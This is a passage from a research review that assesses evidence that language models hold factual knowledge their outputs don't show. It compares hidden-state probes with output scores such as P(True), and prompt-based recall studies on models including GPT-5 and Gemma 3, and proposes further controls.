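The 40% can't be compared directly with the trivia results, because it is a relative gap in K and includes right answers that the models never produced. Gekhman and colleagues' selection test is closer to the trivia experiments. In that test, their probe beat greedy decoding by a little over 3 points for Llama and Mistral, which is within the range of 1 point below to 8 points above that Orgad and colleagues found. A large gap in K can therefore occur alongside a small gain in accuracy.

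The three OLMo 2 results use the same questions and method, but averaging the sampled answers may account for some of the trend with size. None of the studies in the table measured K at several sizes of one model family, so whether the gap Gekhman and colleagues found would shrink in larger models remains untested.

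## Checking the gap against stronger output scores and surface cues

The estimates by Gekhman and colleagues come closest so far to a direct test of hidden knowledge. They compared the probe with the output scores in 12 settings, one for each combination of three models and four relations. The probe had the highest average K in all 12, and every difference was statistically significant. P(True) was the best output score each time. The probe's K exceeded P(True)'s by an average of 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

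Such a gap could also appear without hidden knowledge. A stronger output score might have closed it, or the probe might have ranked answers partly by surface cues. Several studies from 2026 tested these possibilities, but mostly on other kinds of questions, so their results apply only indirectly to the entity questions.

### Listing all the options in the prompt

The size of a gap can depend heavily on which output score a study uses. *Correctness Is a Direction* compares a hidden-state direction with cloze scoring, which scores each option by the probability of its text. On four-option science questions, the direction raised accuracy from 35.0% to 44.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma 2 2B. The paper suggests that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's outputs reflect.

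Cloze scoring is a weak baseline, however. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, by the same authors, reports that the hidden-state direction did worse than prompts that list all the options with letters.

Lettered prompts show the model every option before it chooses, so it can rule out three and pick the fourth without having stored the answer. The hidden-state direction scores each option separately, from text that contains only the question and that option. Part of the lettered prompts' lead may therefore come from seeing the alternatives rather than from reading out the same information better.

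A fairer test would give both scores the same prompt. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) comes closer to this. It trains one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's answers on every benchmark for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, a probe trained on correct options can gain accuracy just by correcting the model's tendency to choose one letter too often. Subtracting each letter's average score would correct this tendency using the outputs alone, so the corrected outputs would be a better baseline than the model's raw choices.

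Each of the four scores in the entity-question study rates one candidate answer at a time. Gekhman and colleagues define a score as a function of a question and a single answer, so a prompt that lists several candidates doesn't strictly count as an external score. But it would be odd to call knowledge hidden if the model picks the right answer when asked to choose between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW".

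Since K counts pairs, the natural test is to prompt the model to choose between one correct and one incorrect candidate, shown in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first option. Twenty random pairs for each of 1,700 questions would take 68,000 prompts, whereas P(True) needs about 370,000 to score some 220 candidates per question. The choices might not form a consistent ranking, because a model can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, but the share of pairs it gets right would still be comparable with K.

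### What remains after correcting the threshold

Villuri and colleagues compared probes with a stronger version of the model's yes-or-no verdict, the margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". They gave Qwen3 models the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. The arguments had 30 structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and the researchers always tested a probe on a structure that wasn't in its training data.

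| Model | Accuracy of the yes-or-no choice | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time because its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, bringing the average margin down to zero and accuracy up to 82%. AUROC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893, so the ranking barely improved.

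Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is a fair criticism of studies that compare a probe with a model's verdicts, but it doesn't apply to K in the same way. K depends only on the order of the answers, which a misplaced threshold doesn't change. The differences in the table's last column are therefore the figures that matter.

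Rounding is an exception. Suppose a right answer has a margin of 5.1 and a wrong one has 4.7, giving P(True) values of 0.994 and 0.991. In a 16-bit format, both round to 0.992, and the strict version of K counts the tie as a failure. A model that says "correct" too readily pushes many candidates into this range. Ranking by the margin, calculated at higher precision, would avoid the problem.

The probe's advantage over the output margin could be larger on factual questions than on logic. The 4B and 8B models were almost perfect on the logic task, so a probe had little room to do better. At 8B, the margin misordered about 2.0% of pairs and the probe about 1.1%. Entity questions are much harder, with only about a fifth of greedy answers correct.

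The maze experiment in the same paper is more informative about tasks the model can only partly do. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, and the 0.6B model had to judge whether the ant ended at a given position. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a difference of 0.118. With four to six moves, they fell to 0.538 and 0.581, so there was little for either to detect. The probe's advantage was larger on the easy mazes than on the logic task, and it may also be larger for facts that a model has only partly learned.

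Recall also differs from both tasks because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to answer. A model checking whether BMW makes the Volvo B58 may retrieve the same mistaken association that led it to produce "BMW". Checking could then fail more often on facts than on logic, though we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

### The wording of P(True)

In the logic experiments, Villuri and colleagues also found a weakness that does affect ranking. They tested 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. When the labels were ordinary words, the margin's AUROC was fairly stable, staying between 0.954 and 0.968 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. But when "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the 4B Qwen model's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

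Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) prompt also uses letters, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. This is the more natural assignment. The ranking can't have been reversed overall, because P(True) beat both likelihood scores in every setting, but the letters may have made P(True) less accurate. Researchers could check by asking for "True" or "False" instead, or by swapping the letters and averaging the results.

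Gemma's prompt may also have widened its gap. Llama and Mistral received some of their instructions in a system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, but Gemma doesn't support system prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues collected answers, they found that joining the system and user messages into one didn't work well enough for Gemma, so they wrote it a different prompt. For P(True), however, they did join the messages, even though Gemma has the largest gap of the three models. A better prompt might bring Gemma's 57% closer to Llama's 14%, and this would be easy to test.

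### Ranking answers by how they look

A probe can't raise its K by detecting that a question is hard, but it can still do so by favouring answers that look right regardless of the question.

Villuri and colleagues found a strong case of this when they had the models write conclusions instead of judging them. They trained a simple classifier on ten visible features of the answers, such as length, format and completeness. On arguments outside its training set, it reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for a probe on the hidden states. Keyword matching decided which answers were correct in these results. When two stronger language models labelled the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the classifier reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. The classifier did well because the models often failed by writing fragments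 or half a conclusion, which is visible without access to hidden states.

Keyword labels cause a separate problem because they depend on which words an answer contains, and hidden states carry information about those words. A probe can therefore learn to predict whether an answer matches the keywords instead of whether it is true. Testing the probe on new questions won't reveal this if their answers are labeled by the same keyword rule.

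The entity-question study is much less exposed to both problems. The models had to reply with only a name, so fragments are probably rare. An LLM judge labelled the answers, and it did well in the hand check. But names still differ in length, completeness and spelling. Some candidate answers also fail for reasons unrelated to the question. "BMW engines" isn't a company, so it can get a low score as a manufacturer even if the score uses no information about the Volvo B58.

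Villuri and colleagues measured this kind of effect by removing the premises from their logic task. A probe given only the conclusion reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one given the premises too, so the conclusion alone was enough for about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing. The proportion varied with the type of error. When the false conclusion negated the true one, the conclusion alone gave an AUROC of 0.933. When it used the same words but swapped two roles, the conclusion alone gave 0.592 and the full text gave 0.915.

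The equivalent check for entity questions would be to train a probe on candidate answers without their questions, or with a different question from the same relation. Its K would show how much of the original probe's K comes from the candidates' names. This K will probably be above 0.5, but the important figure is how much K rises when the probe is given the right question.

### Gold answers the model never produced

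The check matters most for gold answers that the model never produced. On 9% of questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the gold answer above every incorrect candidate even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. These were about one in six of the 56% of questions that had no correct sample. A random ranking of 220 candidates would put the gold answer first about once in 220 questions.

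When the probe selected from the sampled answers, it was right 23.7% of the time on average. Adding the gold answer wherever it was missing also raised this accuracy to 32.0%. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the increase to knowledge that the models hold but can't turn into an answer.

In these cases, however, the probe could be favouring Wikidata's style of naming, since every competing answer comes from the model. This seems less likely for people, whose names usually take the same form everywhere, than for companies and record labels.

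In the maze experiment, Villuri and colleagues took each false position from the true endpoint of another path. True and false positions were therefore equally common, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Researchers could do something similar for entity questions by adding the gold answers to other questions in the same relation as wrong candidates. For the Volvo B58, they might add the Wikidata names of a few aircraft manufacturers. These should be easy to reject, so if the probe ranked them above wrong answers that the model treated as plausible, it would be responding to the source of the name.

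### Adding hidden states to a trained output baseline

If only the probe is trained on labelled examples, the comparison favours it over the model's outputs, even with a good prompt. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed this imbalance by training classifiers on both outputs and hidden states. Their baseline had separate classifiers for token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, the wording of the answer and the wording of the question, plus another that combined their results. They then added a hidden-state classifier to the combination and measured how much AUROC improved.

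This improvement corresponds fairly well to an internal-external gap, because an internal score may use the outputs as well as the hidden states. The baseline is stricter than an ordinary external score, since it also includes the text.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about computer security. In the open-ended task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a weakness or an attack technique. The other task was multiple choice. The last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the pairs that the output baseline put in the wrong order.

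| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of misordered pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple-choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple-choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

Hidden states added about ten times as much in absolute terms on the multiple-choice questions as on the open-ended ones, where the baseline was already nearly perfect. The gains were all similar as a share of the baseline's errors, at 14% to 17%.

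The open-ended task is also a poor test of recall. A response counted as wrong only if it contained a number that didn't exist in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as right. For Qwen, a classifier given only the text of the number reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could learn which ones were real.

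The multiple-choice results are more useful. The hidden states came from the point where the model gave its answer letter, after it had read all the options. Both sides of the comparison therefore had information about every option, unlike when lettered prompts are compared with a direction that uses only one. Llama often explained its choice, and including the full response in the baseline reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052), so hidden states still added something.

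These results pool one answer from each question, so part of the gain may come from recognising hard questions. They are evidence of some information beyond the outputs, but they can't show how much of it would help rank the candidate answers to a single question.

### A baseline from the question alone

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked how much a probe gains from hidden states compared with a classifier that reads only the question. The probe used the hidden state just before the model began its answer. On balanced sets, with equal numbers of questions the model got right and failed to get right, the probe's advantage in accuracy was:

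| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 points | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

PopQA consists of questions about entities, many of them obscure. The difference between the Qwen and Llama families isn't due to size, since the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did only slightly better than the smaller one. Refusals also explain little of it. Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, but its advantage was still 20.8 points after Kazei removed the refusals.

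Kazei's preferred explanation is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training might also make P(True) more accurate, which would fit Llama's small gap on the entity questions, but the two studies used different Llama models and different measures.

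This probe can't contribute to K because it can't distinguish between candidates for the same question. Kazei's baseline also leaves out the model's output probabilities. The results therefore don't estimate hidden knowledge, but they show that a finding from one model family may not hold for another.

### Another model's hidden states

A probe could also succeed because any capable model's hidden states help distinguish plausible answers from implausible ones. *Masked by Consensus* tests for this with probes on a second model's hidden states. The decisive test uses only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The probes are still trained on ordinary samples, because training only on those questions would create a new shortcut. The first model would be wrong whenever the second was right, so a probe could detect whether the second model was right and predict the opposite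 for the first.

On the entity questions, a probe on Llama's hidden states might rank Gemma's candidate answers well because Llama knows the same facts, or because both models' probes rely on how the names look. Repeating the comparison on facts that Llama appears not to know would help separate these explanations. If Llama's probe still did as well on those facts, the case for hidden knowledge in Gemma would be weak.

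### Testing probes on unfamiliar datasets

A probe that relies on patterns specific to one dataset should do worse on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than an output score based on the least likely token of the answer, so the apparent transfer may only reflect information already available in the outputs. The measure was also generous, because it counted a probe as successful even if it ranked incorrect answers above correct ones on a new dataset.

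Transfer worked better between similar tasks. Probes trained on one set of factual questions worked to some extent on others, including a set of multi-step questions, a set about film roles, and TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific ways of representing correctness rather than a universal one.

Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a direction from science questions beat cloze scoring by 6 to 20 points on related exam subjects but did not work on TruthfulQA. A direction from 50 TruthfulQA examples reached 72% to 81% accuracy on that benchmark, compared with 29% to 40% for cloze scoring. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, the directions for different tasks were almost at right angles.

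They interpret this as evidence that models represent factual correctness and resistance to misconceptions separately. A simpler possibility is that TruthfulQA's correct answers share a recognisable style that can be learned from 50 examples. The failure to transfer is consistent with both explanations.

Answers that a model writes itself are a harder test than prepared statements. Servedio and colleagues confirmed some earlier findings about true and false statements but found that generalising to model-generated answers remained difficult. The entity-question probe avoids part of this problem because both its training answers and most of its test candidates come from the model.

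The differences Kazei found between model families also appear when probes are tested on new question sets. Kazei trained probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. Llama's probes beat always predicting the most common outcome by 18.9 points on the set they were trained on and by 15.2 points on the others, keeping 81% of their advantage. For Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average advantage on new sets was negative.

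### A labelling method meant to improve transfer

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove surface cues from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" after each generated answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word matched whether the answer was right. "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong answer both count as a match. When all four combinations are equally common, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

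They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. Each cell gives the AUROC of the balanced method, then that of an ordinary probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

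The balanced method did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, even though the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for Gemma and Llama. This suggests that some information about correctness transfers between sets of factual questions.

The balancing doesn't remove surface cues as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. If right answers tend to be shorter, a short answer followed by "True" and a long answer followed by "False" are both likely to be matches. A probe may therefore be able to predict the label from the answer's length and the added word, without any information about the fact. The two methods also read hidden states at different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

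The same reasoning casts doubt on another of their findings, that small neural networks did better than linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on TriviaQA. Predicting a match between two things favours a non-linear probe, since a linear one can't combine them unless the model has already done so. The result therefore may not mean that Gekhman and colleagues would have measured a larger gap with a non-linear probe. Li and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary labels and far fewer examples. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, a small neural network added only 0.005 to the output baseline, compared with 0.029 for logistic regression.

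The entity-question probe transfers to facts that weren't in its training data, but it has been tested only on the four relations it was trained on. A stricter test would leave out one relation at a time, as Villuri and colleagues did with their argument structures. If K stayed high for spouses after training only on manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe probably wouldn't depend on how company names look. If K fell, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent correctness differently for different relations. A probe that doesn't transfer can still show hidden knowledge if it ranks answers better than any output score.

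### Where the entity-question estimates stand

The estimates of Gekhman and colleagues haven't failed any of these checks, but more than half of the checks haven't been run. The most useful next steps would reuse the existing candidates and labels. Running P(True) with better prompts would test whether a stronger output score narrows the gap, and training a probe on answers without their questions would test how much surface cues contribute to it.

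| Check | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The probe beats answer likelihood, with or without length normalisation | Passed | Higher average K in all 12 settings |
| The probe beats P(True) | Passed for one prompt | Average lead of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma |
| A misplaced yes-or-no threshold can't explain the gap | Passed, apart from rounding | K depends only on the order of the answers |
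| Question difficulty can't explain the gap | Passed | K compares answers to the same question |
| The labels are reliable | Mostly passed | 91% to 100% of accepted answers were right in the hand check |
| The probe works on facts outside its training data | Passed | The training and test facts don't overlap |
| The gap survives P(True) with words, swapped letters and a better Gemma prompt | Not faced | Letters reversed the ranking in one logic test |
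| The gap survives prompts that show two or more candidates | Not faced | Lettered prompts beat a hidden-state direction on multiple-choice questions |
| The gap survives an output classifier trained on the same labels | Not faced | Hidden states still added 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC on security questions |
| K falls when the probe sees answers without their questions | Not faced | Conclusions alone gave an AUROC of 0.817 in the logic task |
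| The probe rejects Wikidata names that belong to other questions | Not faced | No direct evidence |
| The model's own hidden states work better than another model's | Not faced | A small advantage on other factual questions, where the models disagreed |
| The probe works on relations outside its training data | Not faced | Mixed results in other studies |

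## Estimates that use prompts alone, including for frontier models

Researchers trained every probe described so far on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI and Google don't release the parameters of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so outsiders can read the models' text but can't record the hidden states that a probe needs. For most closed models, outsiders also can't get the probability of a given answer, so they can't use answer likelihood either. Researchers therefore ask the same question with different prompts. If a model gets a fact wrong under one prompt and right under another, its parameters probably contained the fact both times.

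Sometimes the first prompt was poor. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly before further training on other material but incorrectly afterwards, as judged by exact match. In 77.3% of these cases, the later answer had the wrong format or was too wordy. When the prompt included four worked examples, the further-trained model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

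### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues applied this idea to 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and four sizes of Google's open Gemma 3. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

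| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, two phrasings | Only a question asking which bassist formed the band | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, two phrasings | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed | Love and Money |

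The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and an LLM judge marked the answers. With g(q) as the share of right answers among those the judge could mark as right or wrong, the definitions are:

- A model has stored a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tests with the passage.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions.

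Calderon and colleagues always tested storage with reasoning switched off, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowledge with and without reasoning. The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
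| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Reasoning recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but at most about 20% of the facts the models hadn't stored. It also made these models' answers more consistent, which wouldn't happen if reasoning only led them to try a wider range of answers.

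Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as common ones but much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes each of the six tests with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would store 99% of facts and know 66%, even though the passage made no difference. The definitions create a smaller gap in real results, since a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others.

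A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the tests with the passage. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and failed on the other 17%. It failed on 35% under the full definition, which also requires the reverse direction, so about half of its recall failures come from that added requirement.

The effect of model size also depends on the denominator. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger Gemma models store more facts but aren't necessarily better at recalling them, because the share of all facts that were stored but not recalled without reasoning rose from 13% at 1B to 40% at 27B. But the share of stored facts that the models recalled also rose with each increase in size, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%.

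The passages could also help a model guess. They average 116 words, and the one in the example names the band's three other founders. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that are hard to guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B stored only 14% of them, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a stronger model guesses better. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how much guessing contributes.

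### Hidden knowledge or the wrong context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt or context might bring out stored facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. This is plausible, since Jiang and colleagues had already recovered facts just by rewording prompts. If they are right, developers could retrieve such facts without a probe.

But *Inside-Out* defines an external score as one that depends only on the question and the candidate answer, so a score from a prompt that contains the original passage isn't external. The passage adds other facts about the subject, and someone has to find it first. To find out who makes the Volvo B58, a person would need the article about the bus, cut off just before the manufacturer's name. A fact that a model can state only after reading such a passage could still count as hidden knowledge. A score would be external if the prompt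 were the same for every question, or if the model wrote the added text itself.

Neither study ran both tests on the same facts. Researchers could do so with an open model such as Gemma 3 27B, by training a probe and checking whether the model can complete in context the facts that only the probe ranks correctly. If the model can complete most of them, Calderon and colleagues' explanation is probably right. If it fails on many, the probe is either detecting something that these prompts miss or relying on surface cues.

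### What reasoning adds

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning text that models write for themselves. They used 250 questions from each of the four relations used in *Inside-Out*, and 1,000 harder questions from SimpleQA-Verified. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answered with reasoning switched on and off.

The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is right, averaged over questions. If c of n samples are right, the estimate for one question is

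pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two right answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%. A high value at large k shows that the model can produce the answer, but not that it can tell which of its answers is right.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the gain was often larger at large k. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't clearly benefit more than the others, so most of the gain probably came from better recall rather than from breaking a problem into parts.

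To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. With this filler, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 0.457 to 0.554 on the entity questions and from 0.206 to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the mode switch alone can't explain the improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

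The filler contains no information about any bus or marriage, so the model must have had the knowledge it needed to answer these extra questions, and the additional tokens gave it more computation to use that knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's accuracy with ordinary reasoning is 56.9% on the entity questions and 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified. If these figures are comparable with the filler results, filler alone provided more than three quarters of the improvement in single-answer accuracy that reasoning did.

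The content of the reasoning helped too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. This worked much better than filler of similar length. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when given its own list of earlier kings. Errors in the recalled facts can also lead to wrong answers. On the entity questions, 71.1% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

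These results point to a gap in the *Inside-Out* comparison, which took P(True) from a single token with no reasoning before it. A model could instead reason about each candidate before giving its verdict, perhaps several times, and the average verdict would still be an external score. If reasoning improves checking as much as it improves answering, part of the probe's lead over P(True) could disappear. Scoring every candidate this way would take a lot of compute, but a sample would be enough for a first estimate.

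*Thinking to Recall* also claims that less capable models have more hidden knowledge, because they gained more from reasoning. No probe was involved. The claim relies on this average of relative gains:

Ω = Σ k × r(k) / Σ k, with r(k) = (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without

The sums run from k = 1 to 100, so large values of k count most. As with relative gaps in K, a low starting value inflates the result. The results also cover only three models, from two families.

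WikiProfile offers some support for a weaker version of the claim. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash had stored but failed to recall 46% of all facts, compared with 31% for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning, both models recalled about 42% of these facts. The less capable model left more stored facts unexpressed, but these results don't show what a probe would find in either model.

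### Right tokens among the top candidates

With an open model, researchers can also look for the right answer among the tokens that the model ranked highly but didn't choose. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the k most probable tokens matches the right answer. They tested nine open models on questions about general knowledge, films and books.

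For Llama 3 8B, on general questions about common entities, Hits@1 was 17.2% and Hits@100 was 90.5%. Hits@5 is 57.9% in the paper's text but 48.3% in its detailed results. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models know far more than their answers show.

However, a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "Birmingham", the tokens "mining" and "hamster" both match. With 100 tokens per question, many questions will have a match by chance. Researchers could estimate the rate of chance matches by comparing each list of tokens with the answer to a different question, then subtract that rate. Without such a baseline, they can't treat 90.5% as the share of facts the model knows.

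Another of their experiments is more convincing because the model had to produce a whole answer. The prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure". When it did, the researchers removed that reply and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue. On the same general questions, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but barely changed for Mistral 7B, from 16.5% to 16.7%. The option to say "unsure" had therefore suppressed some right answers, but the gain for Llama 3 8B was under four points, far less than one might expect from Hits@100.

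### Checking develops before producing

A model may also recognise an answer it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this difference arises in training. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models from four families on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could produce the answers, accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

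All eight models learned to check answers before they could produce them, and at some points their checking was well above chance while production was still near zero. When training continued on unrelated facts, their accuracy at producing the answers fell sharply, while their accuracy at checking them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model might therefore still recognise a fact it can no longer state, if that fact was rarely mentioned or came early in training.

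The same pattern appeared in closed models. Asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts the correct score and rejects the incorrect one in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of pairs, so K would be 0.70 under the strict rule. With half credit for ties, K would be 0.84. These estimates are about as close as an outsider can get to K for a closed model. They are not directly comparable to the 50% for producing a score, because random verdicts would give a K of 0.25 under the strict rule and 0.50 with half credit, while a random guess at a game's score would almost never be right.

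More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve either ability in the closed models, which seems to conflict with WikiProfile and *Thinking to Recall*. This may be because those two studies switched reasoning on and off, while Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort. It may also be because few related facts could help a model recall the exact score of a game.

When models check answers, they can accept outdated ones, which is a weakness for entity questions. When the researchers replaced the answer to an invented fact with a new one and continued training, models produced the new answer but often accepted both. P(True) could similarly give high scores to both a person's former and current spouse, or to a company's old and new owners, and such near-ties lower its K. A probe might separate the two answers better, but nobody has tested this.

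The first-token experiments of Sok and colleagues show why it is hard to turn recognition into an answer. Four open models were more confident in their continuation after the correct start than after a comparable wrong one for 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. But when Llama 3.1 8B searched over 36 possible first characters on its own, it gained little. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, yet the model usually remained more confident in its own wrong start. A probe could help in such cases, because the right answer is available but the output score ranks it too low.

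### Facts that seem to be missing

Other evidence suggests that many of the facts a model fails to state are not stored in the model. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia about Arab culture. Each model answered every question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. The researchers labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right.

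Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. For 91% to 98% of these, none of the eight answers was right. Reasoning helped a little. For Gemma 4 12B, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, using about twenty times as many reasoning tokens added 4.6 points in Arabic.

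Models from different families also failed on largely the same facts. Of the facts that at least one of two models didn't know, both failed on 75% to 91%. Of the facts that at least one knew, both knew 16% to 61%. Much of the overlap in failures is unavoidable when models know almost none of the facts, but it was above chance for every pair. Aijaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' training data lack the same facts.

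Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the facts are missing rather than hard to extract, but eight samples are too few to show this. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 66% chance of never appearing in eight attempts. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked the recorded answer first on 9% of questions even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Aijaz and colleagues also trained a probe, which separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The probe's input was only the question, so its results can't show how the model would rank candidate answers. They acknowledge that a fact nobody can extract is lost in practice, whether or not the model stores it.

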